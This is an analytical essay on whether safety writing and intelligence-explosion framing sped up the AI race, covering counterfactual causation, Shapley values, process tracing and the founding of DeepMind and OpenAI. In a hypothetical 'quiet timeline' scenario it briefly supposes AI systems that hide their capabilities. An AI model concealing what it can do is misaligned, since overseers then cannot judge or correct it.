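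In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, the economist Tyler Cowen quoted the passage about the three companies and said he would give it "a different valence". He accepted the influence and congratulated the movements on it, remarking that ideas often lie behind technology. He also thought interest in funding AI safety could not be separated from AI progress, since few people would care about safety without progress. Anthropic was then raising $5 billion to outdo OpenAI, and Cowen's advice was to "solve for the equilibrium", meaning to work out how everyone else will respond to a move before making it.

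Cowen's last point describes another way safety talk could speed up AI. He wrote that in American politics the national security establishment "owns" existential risk and threats from foreign powers, much as voters trust Democrats more on Social Security. More talk of doomsday would therefore give security officials more control over AI, and he thought they were unlikely to regulate it the way Brussels would. For this reason he called the doomsters "the greatest accelerationists". Cowen's agreement adds little to Habryka's case about the laboratories, because he took the claim from Habryka and offered no evidence of his own. But his prediction about security officials can be checked against what governments did.

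Race talk may also have given people who wanted AI to slow down a reason to leave its fastest developers alone. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that safety proponents started the best AI companies for safety reasons, and that OpenAI's creation "probably started a race" against DeepMind. He then asks why the safety movement doesn't fight these companies as environmentalists fight oil firms. One answer is that a campaign of shame would hurt the companies most responsive to it. Facebook might then build superintelligence in 2044, or China in 2048, instead of OpenAI in 2040. Alexander made the dates up, and he notes that a gap of thirty years might change the answer.

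### A later start and a faster finish

Habryka's critics can grant that the safety community brought AI forward and still doubt that a delay would have helped. The quiet-timeline essay on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, describes how the delay might have gone. In its scenario, Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories fund their own work on language models, and the spending rarely comes up on their earnings calls. Because nobody is pressing for safety, developers seldom pay for the human ratings that RLHF needs, so the models are blunt and unpredictable. Vendors eventually sell safety work as "variance control".

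In the story, hobbyists are the first to discover that much larger models work much better. They can't afford to keep scaling up, and over the next couple of years the big companies quietly adopt the idea. By the start of 2027, billions of dollars are going into models that run on newer hardware than ours did at the same stage. Outsiders think progress has levelled off, but the companies are already using systems far more capable than anything on sale, and some of these systems hide what they can do. Progress in the quiet world has roughly caught up with the schedule of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, but people there have prepared far less for it.

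The essay, which disclaims any value as evidence, also dismisses the usual alternative, in which the same technology arrives later and people use the extra years to make it safe, as "equally fictitious". The quiet timeline depends on at least five assumptions:

1. Interest in AGI disappears along with the safety movement. In the story, the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never worry, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. That removes far more than the writings of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.
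2. No other ambitious founder fills the gap, although the main technical advances arrive anyway.
3. Rich companies fail for years to notice that bigger models pay.
4. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful regardless, so the money buys more when it finally comes.
5. Warnings about advanced AI don't come from anyone else, and accidents lead companies to fix particular faults without asking what more capable systems might do.

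The fast finish depends heavily on cheap chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. In this history, pressure from European antitrust regulators during the pandemic helps persuade ASML to license its technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and others. It is hard to see how the absence of a safety movement would have caused ASML to do so. Without the licensing, a sudden increase in investment would run into a chip shortage, and the surge would be slower.

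The costs are also hard to believe. In the story, a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars, but the real one cost a hundred million or more. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the delay is four years at most. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, four years would cut $100 million to $25 million, and reaching $5 million would take more than eight years. Better methods could account for the rest of the reduction, but a smaller, less active field would probably have found fewer of them.

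The assumption that large companies were slow to notice the value of scale is easier to defend. Google had a chatbot but kept it in-house until ChatGPT put pressure on it to release one. Large companies moved very quickly once they had a rival to fear, but commercial fear did not create that rival. If no company had set out to build AGI, they might have gone on watching one another and doing little. This supports the claim that the race would have been delayed, but it doesn't show whether a sprint would have followed. Extra hardware available after the delay would shorten the later stages only if progress came mainly from scale. If progress depended on a long series of ideas, each building on the last, researchers in a delayed race would still have to work through them in order.

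### The industry's own words

Some people think that talk does influence the race, but that the influential talk comes from industry. Axios describes industry leaders and policy experts promoting a contest with China to break the "superintelligence" barrier. According to Asia Times, technology executives tie AGI dates to presidential terms or national dominance, and lawmakers invoke AGI to justify massive investments. Grba (2025), an artist and researcher, traces how speculation about superintelligence has influenced industry practice, corporate rhetoric and the academic study of existential risk. On this view, philosophers' scenarios would have had few readers in government if companies had not found them useful. Governance researchers would then bear little of the blame, but this view doesn't explain where the executives got their ideas.

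### A race needs a finish line

The best argument that the idea of self-improving machines could start or change a race between huge companies and states is that a race to dominate needs a finish line, and ordinary competition doesn't have one. *Against racing to AGI* says "there is no GDP race". Countries compete over growth indefinitely, and none reaches a level of output after which the others might as well stop. AGI can be the goal of a race if the first to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage, and coming second is far less frightening if it doesn't. An intelligence explosion is the usual explanation of how a small lead could become so large. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* finds that lasting dominance requires a breakthrough the leader can defend. Its example is an AI system that improves itself faster than humans could, though it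 doubts that one is coming.

Suppose that being ahead earns a company an extra 4 a year in sales. Now suppose the company also believes that AI will take over AI research at some moment in the next five years, with every moment equally likely, and that whoever is ahead at that moment will collect a prize worth 100. Each year ahead then also brings a one-in-five chance of the prize. That chance is worth 20, so the value of a one-year lead rises from 4 to 24. Even if the company gives this story only a one-in-ten chance of being true, a one-year lead is worth 6.

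As long as the date is unknown, a company that believes in the finish line behaves much like a company in a richer market. The belief changes its behavior more when the date seems near. If the company is sure the finish line is within three months, leading for those three months is worth 101, of which sales account for 1. Pausing for a few weeks of safety testing, which would lose it almost nothing in an ordinary market, could then lose it nearly all of that value. If the finish-line argument is right, the framing should do most harm when people think an intelligence explosion is close.

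*AI 2027* dramatises the idea. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* summarises the scenario, in which the people in charge feel they must keep building more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. The scenario's "Slowdown" ending leads to enormously beneficial AI, while its "Race" ending leads to wildly superintelligent machines dominating the galaxy. The scenario is therefore a warning against racing, but the warning works only if the pressure to race is convincing, and a reader who already distrusts China may remember only the pressure.

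An explosion alone would not create a finish line, though. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks advocates of racing what they would do after winning. If the United States reached AGI a year or two before China and then let China catch up, it would have won nothing lasting. Lawfare concludes that, short of pre-emptively conquering a peaceful competitor, "there is no finish line in an AI arms race". A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind an American superintelligence unless its advantage is immediately decisive, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Even if the finish line is imaginary, belief in it may still speed people up, and American policy is evidence of that belief. In 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race", which,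 according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, promised overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to whichever country achieves dominance.

### Racing without a finish line

Companies and governments have often raced hard without being able to say where the race would end. Microsoft's anxiety about Google in 2019 concerned search results and email. Rendall and colleagues note that the fear of being overtaken was also present in earlier arms races. According to Foreign Affairs, the US government treated the space race and the nuclear build-up as contests with a single finish line, as it now treats AI. But the nuclear build-up is better described as a race without one, since the Soviet Union was still adding warheads in the 1980s, long after each side could destroy the other.

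Ordinary competition can have a finish line, but the loser can usually recover. An American president set a finish line for the Moon landing for the sake of prestige. In commerce, the first company to file a patent can shut out the rest, and an investor who expects a monopoly is betting on something similar. IBM lost control of the personal computer to Microsoft and went on making money elsewhere, whereas someone who expects an intelligence explosion may doubt that the loser will get another chance at anything.

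The disagreement is partly about what "race" means. If a race must have a goal state, Microsoft and Google were not racing in 2023, even though Nadella called it a race, and the finish-line argument is true by definition. It is more useful to ask how believing in a finish changes what people do. If the argument is right, believers will care more about having the best model than about spreading a good one, and will refuse delays that an ordinary business would accept. This fits the contrast between American companies, which spend enormous sums in pursuit of AGI, and Chinese companies, which compete on efficiency and adoption, although American companies also have more money and better chips. The argument explains the form of the race well. It also gives a reason to expect a faster race, but it gives no estimate of how much faster and does not show that there would otherwise have been no race.

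The order of events doesn't settle the question. Microsoft's reasons for wanting to catch up with Google in search had nothing to do with self-improving AI. But DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI years before anyone could make much money from a chatbot.

Commentators sometimes add a finish line to the competition between governments. South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* suggests that the prospect of losing the AI race to the Americans would have terrified Beijing. Others have called China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 a new "Sputnik moment" for Washington, after the Soviet satellite that spurred the Americans towards the Moon. Both points are about prestige and catching up, but the article then describes today's AI, which drives cars and teaches children to read, as the warm-up, and AGI as the race. China's 2030 target is a finish line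 of a sort, but a country can miss it and keep competing in 2031.

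## How to estimate the contribution of one cause among several

Critics and defenders of the safety writers disagree about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the cause in question, after everything else had adjusted. Nobody can rerun the past fifteen years without Bostrom's book. Judges, philosophers and political scientists face the same difficulty with any event that happens only once, and their methods at least make it possible to identify the guesses a conclusion depends on.

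### The but-for test

Courts in the English-speaking world usually begin with the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a court considers whether the victim would have suffered the same harm if the defendant had not acted. If so, the defendant usually escapes liability. The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on a similar idea in 1973, writing that a cause must make a difference from what would have happened without it.

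For AI, the test is whether a race would remain if the intelligence-explosion framing were removed and everyone adjusted. If one would, the framing did not cause it. Most of the reply to the critics is a version of this argument.

The test gives strange results when two or more causes were each enough to produce the outcome, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose two assassins shoot a dictator at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. He would still have died if either assassin had stayed at home, so by this test, neither caused his death. Similarly, if the profits from AI were enough to start a race, and rivalry between governments was enough too, the test assigns each of them zero contribution. Anyone who checks the causes one at a time will conclude that nothing started the race. Showing that the race would have happened without the safety writers therefore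 doesn't show much about their contribution if the same is true of every other proposed cause.

Sometimes one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced, which philosophers call pre-emption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example in which assassins A and B both take aim at a dictator, and B holds his fire when he sees A pull her trigger. A killed the dictator, but if she hadn't fired, B would have killed him. Lewis dealt with this by splitting the events into steps. Once A's bullet is in the air, B has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A. A company that drops its plans for a laboratory because a rival has just opened one is in B's position.

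Breaking the story into steps doesn't help if nothing stops the backup cause before the effect happens. Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and smashes it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy broke the bottle, but the breaking didn't depend on her rock at any stage, because Billy's was on its way throughout. Much the same is true if one company releases a chatbot and another would have released its own a few months later. Hitchcock (2007) says there have been many attempts to solve the problems of pre-emption and overdetermination, "none entirely satisfactory".

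The puzzle is easier if we separate responsibility for an outcome from the difference someone made to it. Suzy is responsible for the broken bottle, but she only made it break a moment sooner.

Courts mostly care about responsibility, so they often set the but-for test aside when there are several culprits. When two wrongdoers each did enough to cause the harm, courts hold both liable, and they do the same when any two of three factors would have been enough. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly about COVID-19 in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Insurers had sold policies that covered business losses from disease near the premises, typically within 25 miles. They argued that a local case counted as a cause only if the losses would not have happened without it. The court held instead that every case in the country up to the date of a government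 measure was an equally effective cause of that measure, though no single case was necessary or sufficient.

A critic could say something similar about one report among hundreds. But the judges were deciding who should pay under an insurance contract, while a researcher wondering whether to publish needs to know what publishing would change.

In 2000, Lewis proposed a new theory of causation that covers whether, when and how an event happens, which suits separate questions about the existence, timing, intensity and form of the AI race. But under this theory almost anything can count as a cause. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. We would ordinarily say the rain caused the delay, not the fire. Likewise, someone who brought the AI race forward by two years caused it to start earlier but did not cause the race itself. That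 is a lesser responsibility, though it may still be a serious one.

Lewis's work also suggests that an alternative history should keep everything as it was until the moment of the change, change as little as possible, and then let events run on. The quiet-timeline essay breaks this rule by changing the chip industry as well as removing the safety writers, so it mixes the effects of the two changes.

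### Three causes of one race

Suppose we could score the intensity of the AI race from 0 to 100, based on things like spending, the speed of releases and skipped safety tests. The example has three causes: commerce (C), rivalry between governments (G) and intelligence-explosion framing (F). All the numbers are invented.

| Causes at work | Intensity of the race |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| F alone | 10 |
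| G alone | 30 |
| C alone | 60 |
| G and F | 50 |
| C and F | 75 |
| C and G | 80 |
| C, G and F | 100 |

The marginal contribution of a cause is the difference it makes, given the other causes already at work. Removing F from the full race lowers the score from 100 to 80, so F's marginal contribution is 20 points. Removing G lowers the score by 25 points, and removing C lowers it by 50. These add up to 95, not 100, because marginal contributions need not sum to the total when causes overlap or strengthen each other. F adds only 10 points by itself but 20 where G is already present, possibly because an official who already fears a foreign rival is more receptive to the idea that the race can be won.

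If people agree to call anything that scores 50 or more a race, there is still a race without F, which leaves a score of 80. Defenders can truthfully say that there would have been a race anyway, and critics that the framing added a fifth of its intensity. But there is also still a race without G, at 75, and, just barely, without C, at 50, so none of the three causes passes the but-for test for the existence of the race. If people instead reserved the word for scores of 90 or more, all three would pass. Much of the argument over whether a race would have happened anyway could therefore be about how hard companies and governments have to compete before we call it a race.

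### Sharing the total

The Shapley value divides an outcome among causes by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could be added. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Three causes can arrive in six orders, and in each order we record how many points each cause adds when it arrives.

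| Order of arrival | C adds | G adds | F adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, G, F | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| C, F, G | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| G, C, F | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| G, F, C | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| F, C, G | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| F, G, C | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 55.8 | 28.3 | 15.8 |

Each row adds up to 100, and so do the averages, apart from rounding. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for the method partly for this reason. Two donors who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 can each claim the whole benefit if they count what would have happened without them. By the same reasoning, neither Newton nor Leibniz gets any credit for calculus, because each invented it independently of the other. The Shapley value gives each person half the credit in both cases.

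The method also gives the same result whichever cause came first, which matters in a dispute where each side treats its favourite cause as part of the background. Sempere imagines a government that builds vaccination clinics and a charity that sends parents reminders. People tend to credit the extra vaccinations to whichever came second. In the AI example, someone who takes commerce for granted and adds the framing afterwards gives the framing 15 or 20 points, depending on whether G is already there, while someone who begins with the framing gives it only 10.

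Sempere also gives an AI example, in which ten people copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and publish their copies. The first copy does all the harm, but each person can say that the other nine would have done it anyway. If the harm is 10 million units, the Shapley value assigns 1 million to each person, which seems fairer than holding none of them responsible.

But if one of the ten held back, he would not prevent his share of 1 million units of harm. He would prevent none, because the other nine would still publish. A Shapley share does not measure what removing a cause would do, because the average includes situations that do not exist. F's 15.8 is partly an average over races without commerce and races without rival governments. Today's race has both, so removing the framing from it would lower the score by 20.

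The gap is wider if the outcome is whether there is a race. Suppose a score of 50 or more counts as 1 (a race) and anything lower counts as 0 (no race). F turns the 0 into a 1 in only one of the six orders, when it is added after G and before C, so its share is one sixth, even though removing it would not end the race.

Credit shares can also mislead people who are choosing between projects. Suppose one project would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9 per cent certain to pay for it and it has no use for extra money. A second project would save one life and has no other backer. If a new donor treats herself and the other donor as equals, each gets credit for 1.5 lives, so the first project looks better. But her money would save only 0.003 lives there on average, compared with one life at the second project. Supporters of the Shapley value answer that she should treat the other donor's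 commitment as fixed. That is a good answer, but it makes the calculation nearly the same as asking what would happen without her.

In *Shapley values II*, Sempere (2020) considers similar objections by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He also outlines a proof that no rule for dividing credit can have every property we would like, so people have to choose which flaw to accept.

A cause's share can also depend on how finely we divide the other causes. In Sempere's vaccination example, the reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000, although the reminders haven't changed. In the AI example, dividing commerce into customers and investors, each useless without the other, changes F's share only from 15.8 to 15.4, because F adds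 something even when one of them is missing. Other numbers would give a larger shift, so anyone who quotes a share should also list the causes.

To find the shares in the AI example, we needed scores for seven combinations of causes, but we can observe only one of them, the race with all three. With ten causes we would need 1,023 scores. The marginal contribution of F requires only two, one for the race as it is and one for the race without F, so we have to imagine only one situation that didn't happen. That is a good practical reason to prefer the marginal contribution, except when the purpose is to divide blame.

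### Years of acceleration

A cause can also change the date of an event. Suppose a founder opens a laboratory, and we want to know how much sooner it exists because of her. Historians might judge that someone else would have opened a similar one after one year with probability 0.5, after three years with probability 0.3, or after five years with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented as well. The expected acceleration is

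0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.4 years.

The most likely answer is still one year, but the average depends heavily on the less likely outcomes. If we add a 10 per cent chance that nobody would have tried for 20 years and reduce the other probabilities in proportion, the average rises to 0.9 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 20, or about 4.2 years. Nearly half of that comes from the 10 per cent chance. Two historians could agree about every plausible replacement and still differ by years because one gives the remote possibility a higher probability. The guesses under Habryka's post about the safety community's effect would have been easier to compare if people had given a range of dates with a probability for each.

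The 2.4-year figure is the effect of removing one founder. Removing the idea that inspired her is a bigger change, because her likely replacements may have read the same books she did. If the books had never appeared, the probabilities might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead, which would make the expected acceleration 3.6 years. A defender who points to the many other people who wanted to build AGI at the time should check where those people got the idea.

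Founding a laboratory earlier does not bring every later event forward by the same amount. A laboratory that opens later starts with cheaper chips and can copy other people's results. If it makes up half of a 2.4-year delay, today's systems are only 1.2 years ahead of where they would have been. If the early laboratory also inspired rivals and drew in investors, the gap may have grown instead. An estimate of acceleration therefore needs a stated endpoint, such as the founding of a company, the first profitable product or the capability of models now.

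### A body of ideas and one more report

Critics often switch between the influence of everything written about an intelligence explosion and the influence of the next paper. The next paper could have a tiny influence even if the literature as a whole has a large one. A researcher deciding whether to publish can affect only the next paper's influence.

The effect of one more report depends on a chain of steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official has a 0.3 chance of reading it. If she reads it, it has a 0.2 chance of changing her beliefs, and if it does, she has a 0.1 chance of acting differently as a result. The chance that all three happen is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

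Someone else might think each step is three times as likely, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their product is 0.162, or about 16 per cent. A threefold disagreement about each step seems modest when nobody has measured any of them, but over three steps it becomes a 27-fold disagreement about the result. This explains how sensible people can disagree about whether the same report is harmless or reckless.

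Many reports together can have a much larger effect than one more report adds. If a hundred reports reach the same official and each has an independent 0.6 per cent chance of changing what she does, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45 per cent. A hundred-and-first report adds only about 0.3 of a percentage point, partly because an earlier one may already have changed her decision. With the higher figure of 16 per cent, the chance that at least one of twenty reports succeeds is 97 per cent. Anyone who accepts that figure should be able to explain why so many officials have received many reports and done nothing.

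The weakest assumption here is that each report has an independent effect. An official who has ignored fifty reports will probably ignore the next fifty, which makes the combined effect smaller than 45 per cent. But the idea may also gain respectability as more people repeat it, so that the fiftieth report persuades someone who dismissed the first.

The probability of each step also has to be conditional on the earlier steps. The people most likely to read about an intelligence explosion are often those who already expect one, so a report may change fewer minds among its readers than it would among officials in general. The chain also leaves out other routes, such as an official hearing about the report from an aide who read a newspaper column about it.

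The chain also doesn't show whether the official speeds up or slows down. She may hurry because of the prize or hold back because of the danger. If two thirds of the officials who act on the report hurry and one third become more careful by the same amount, most of the effects cancel out, and the net push towards racing falls from 0.6 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

### Process tracing

The probabilities in the chain are easier to judge with process tracing, which tests a causal claim by looking for the documents, meetings and dates that each step implies. According to the abstract of an article by the methodologist James Mahoney, on BetterEvaluation, such an inquiry has to establish that the supposed cause happened, that the outcome happened, and that the first led to the second. People often skip the first two because they seem obvious.

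*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) stresses careful description, using the example of a 1999 study by Tannenwald. She argued that horror at the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 created a taboo that influenced later American policy. She first had to show that people were horrified, how widespread the horror was, and that it amounted to a taboo. She drew on official documents, memoirs and biographies, and then compared her explanation with other reasons for not using the weapons. A study of the AI race would likewise have to find out how many officials believed in an intelligence explosion, and how firmly, before it could connect the belief to a policy.

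Collier sorts evidence by how it strengthens or weakens a claim. A hypothetical example is the claim that the intelligence explosion framing led a government to relax a safety rule.

| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly weaker | Officials attended a talk about the intelligence explosion |
| Hoop | Still possible, but not confirmed | Eliminated | Officials had met the idea before they chose the policy |
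| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | A private memo from before the decision gives the explosion as the reason |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rival explanations eliminated | Eliminated | A complete record of the discussions shows officials rejecting the change until the explosion argument won them over |

Evidence as strong as that in the last row is rare, and BetterEvaluation warns evaluators not to expect it. Mahoney notes that a hoop test or a smoking gun becomes only a straw in the wind if we doubt the date of a meeting or the honesty of a memo. Memos can also mislead because officials write some of them to justify decisions they have already made.

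A hoop test can also be too easy to pass. By the mid-2020s most people who worked on AI policy had heard of an intelligence explosion, so an official's having heard of it before a decision is weak evidence that it influenced the decision. Dates are more useful for ruling out influence. If a government drafted its plan before anyone involved had heard of the idea, the idea did not inspire the plan, though it may have affected what happened to the plan later.

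Collier presents his categories as a rule of thumb, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends newer work that puts the strength of evidence on a scale. The basic calculation uses Bayes' rule to update a probability. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that the framing changed a policy, and we search the archive for a private memo that gives an intelligence explosion as the reason. If the framing did change the policy, we have a 30 per cent chance of finding such a memo. If it didn't, we have a 2 per cent chance, because someone might have written one for show. Finding the memo raises our estimate from 20 per cent to 79 per cent, while finding nothing lowers it only to 15 per cent. These numbers are invented, but such lopsided results are common. Most influence leaves no memo, so an empty archive should not do much to reassure people who defend the framing.

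Process tracers also have to consider whether rival explanations can both be true. Collier's original table works best if only one can be. In the addendum he credits Zaks with showing that rivals may also be compatible, as commerce and the intelligence-explosion framing plainly are. Proof that a company wanted to sell more software does not rule out that its chief executive also had superintelligence in mind. Showing that commerce was enough requires evidence of what the company would have done on commercial grounds alone, such as an internal forecast that justified the spending without counting on an explosion.

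### Comparing periods, countries and documents

Process tracing follows one decision closely, while comparison uses cases that differ in whether the framing was present. The simplest version compares a country before and after the idea became popular, but too many other things change over the same years. If race talk and spending both rose after 2022, the release of ChatGPT could explain both.

A better comparison uses a second country to estimate what would have happened without talk of an intelligence explosion. Suppose an index of AI spending rises from 40 to 100 in a country where such talk is common, and from 40 to 80 in one where it is rare. If the two indexes would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the talk accounts for 20 points of the first country's 60-point rise.

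The United States and China fit this method badly, although they are the obvious pair to compare. American companies have more money and better chips, so the two countries might have grown at different speeds even without any talk of an intelligence explosion. Close rivals also make poor controls because they react to each other. If 10 of the second country's 40 points are a response to the first country's spending, then its ordinary growth was only 30 points, and the effect of the framing in the first country was 30 points instead of 20. The framing would also have added 10 points in the second country, which barely uses it.

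It can also help to compare companies in the same country that have similar customers and investors but differ in whether their leaders believe in an intelligence explosion. Another comparison is with earlier technologies. American alarm over Japanese semiconductors, for example, grew without any theory of self-improving machines. But a few such cases cannot support a precise estimate, and companies whose leaders disagree about superintelligence usually differ in other ways too.

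Researchers can also count words in companies' quarterly earnings calls, where executives answer questions from financial analysts, and in government strategies, speeches and consultation papers. They could choose terms in advance, such as "superintelligence" and "recursive self-improvement" for the intelligence explosion framing and "demand", "customers" and "market share" for commerce. They would then count how often each term appears per 10,000 words and see whether the framing terms became more common before or after spending rose.

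Raw word counts are not enough, because a text can mention an idea without relying on it. Someone has to read each use. In a policy paper that uses "superintelligence" 20 times, eight uses might dismiss the idea, seven might mention it in passing and only five might give it as a reason for doing something. A count of "AGI" would include White House adviser Krishnan's dismissal of the idea that it is imminent.

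What executives say also depends on their audience. They talk about revenue on earnings calls because their listeners care about it, but they may write about transforming civilisation in an essay for potential recruits. Either source alone would give a distorted picture of their motives. Comparing documents of the same kind over time is more informative, as is looking for places where someone departs from what the audience wants to hear.

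### Common errors

A company's later adoption of a phrase does not prove that the idea influenced it. The company might plan a data centre in March, first hear of an intelligence explosion in June and use the idea in July to promote the data centre to investors. Influence requires some decision to change after the company encounters the idea. Even then, a third event may have caused both the talk and the decision. If an impressive new model leads philosophers to write more about explosions and companies to spend more, the writing and the spending will rise together although neither caused the other.

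Founders' accounts of why they started their companies need to be read with care. A founder has a reason to stress safety when recruiting idealists and sales when talking to investors. In a lawsuit, he may need to show that he kept to a mission, or that he never made a promise. People also remember events as more orderly than they were. Messages written at the time, to colleagues who already knew the situation, are usually better evidence than interviews ten years later. An admission that hurts the speaker, such as Habryka's regrets, deserves more weight than a boast.

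An honest founder may know that a book persuaded him, but he is in no better position than anyone else to know whether another company would have appeared without him. Researchers who interview only successful founders also miss the people who read the same book and founded nothing, and those who never read it and tried to build AGI anyway.

A subtler mistake is to remove one cause and hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. If we imagine that one leading laboratory never existed but its rivals behaved as they did, we may overestimate its effect, because another company might have taken its place. But the rivals might also have slowed down without a competitor to chase, in which case we would underestimate it.

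The two-firm game from the commercial case shows how large this error can be. In the version with a shared disaster, speed costs 2 and the expected loss from disaster is 2, so each firm does best by matching its rival. Suppose firm A believes in a superintelligence prize worth 4 and firm B does not. A gains 1 from speed if B is slow and 3 if B is fast, so A goes fast either way and B follows. If we remove A's belief but keep B going fast, A still gains 1 by racing, so the belief seems to have made no difference. If we let B respond as well, removing the belief makes it possible for both firms to slow down, and neither then has a reason to speed up again. They might also keep racing, since each still does best by matching a fast rival.

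## Would the leading AI labs have been founded without the idea of an intelligence explosion?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and a year later Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI because they did not want Google to build general AI first. In 2021 a group of researchers who had lost faith in Altman left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Each company was partly a reaction to the one before, so a change to DeepMind's history could have changed the other two. OpenAI's founders left the best records, because Musk's later lawsuit against the company made their emails public.

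### DeepMind

Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said at a launch event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens. Hassabis wrote a best-selling computer game at about sixteen, studied computer science at Cambridge, and soon afterwards founded a games company, Elixir, hoping to put early AI into its products. Neither his early ambition nor this work required a theory of superintelligence.

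Legg had been closer to the safety debate. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he put a 50 per cent chance on human-level AI by 2028. According to TIME, he says he first made that forecast years earlier. He liked to raise AGI and its risks with DeepMind job applicants to see how they reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers". Shortly before the company opened, he described in an online comment a parent organisation that would back several AGI teams and focus on safety once one of them made serious progress.

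The money came from the investor Peter Thiel. Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, an essay about Mallaby's biography. Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess, pitched the company at Thiel's house the next day and sold half of it for about $2 million. Mallaby says there was "no plan B", because nobody else would fund an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away.

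Hassabis could easily have met Thiel without Yudkowsky's introduction, because he had come to California to find investors, Thiel was at the same conference, and chess gave them something to talk about. The conference would be harder to replace, because it existed for people who took superintelligence seriously. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same biography, Thiel backed DeepMind partly because the bet was contrarian, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. If he was right that AI had become mainstream, then without the conference Hassabis might have found other willing investors two or three years later.

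Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much AI safety work, also invested in DeepMind, but people sometimes exaggerate his role. He pointed out in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had missed the first round and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

By 2013 DeepMind was attracting richer buyers. Google wanted it, and Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg mainly to keep a second bidder interested. Google bought DeepMind for £400 million at the start of 2014 and, by Mallaby's account, later spent nearly a billion dollars a year on its research. Google had already opened its own research group, Google Brain, in 2011. Without the idea of an intelligence explosion, Hassabis would probably have founded DeepMind a few years later or taken a job at Google. Either way, Google would have had strong AI researchers by the mid-2010s.

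### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Musk and Hassabis met because Thiel had invested in both their companies. According to Mallaby, Musk said that a colony on Mars would give humanity a refuge, and Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to work on AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis said Musk lacked the computing power.

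This happened before Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014, so the book cannot have started Musk's interest in AI, though it probably strengthened his fear of it. That August, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a group co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. Altman praised Bostrom's book on his blog that winter. Both men had therefore encountered these ideas before they planned OpenAI, so the claim that safety writing influenced its founding passes a hoop test.

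The plans start with an email from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015, reprinted in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to everything.

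The claim that a race was coming anyway is now used to defend the safety writers, but it was also one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. Altman believed it seven years before ChatGPT was released.

Musk's reasons were similar. In November 2015 he told Altman in an email that he was willing to give OpenAI time he would otherwise have spent on SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". Field describes the email, a court exhibit, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. It is strong evidence of Musk's motives, because he wrote it privately, to someone who already agreed with him, before the laboratory opened.

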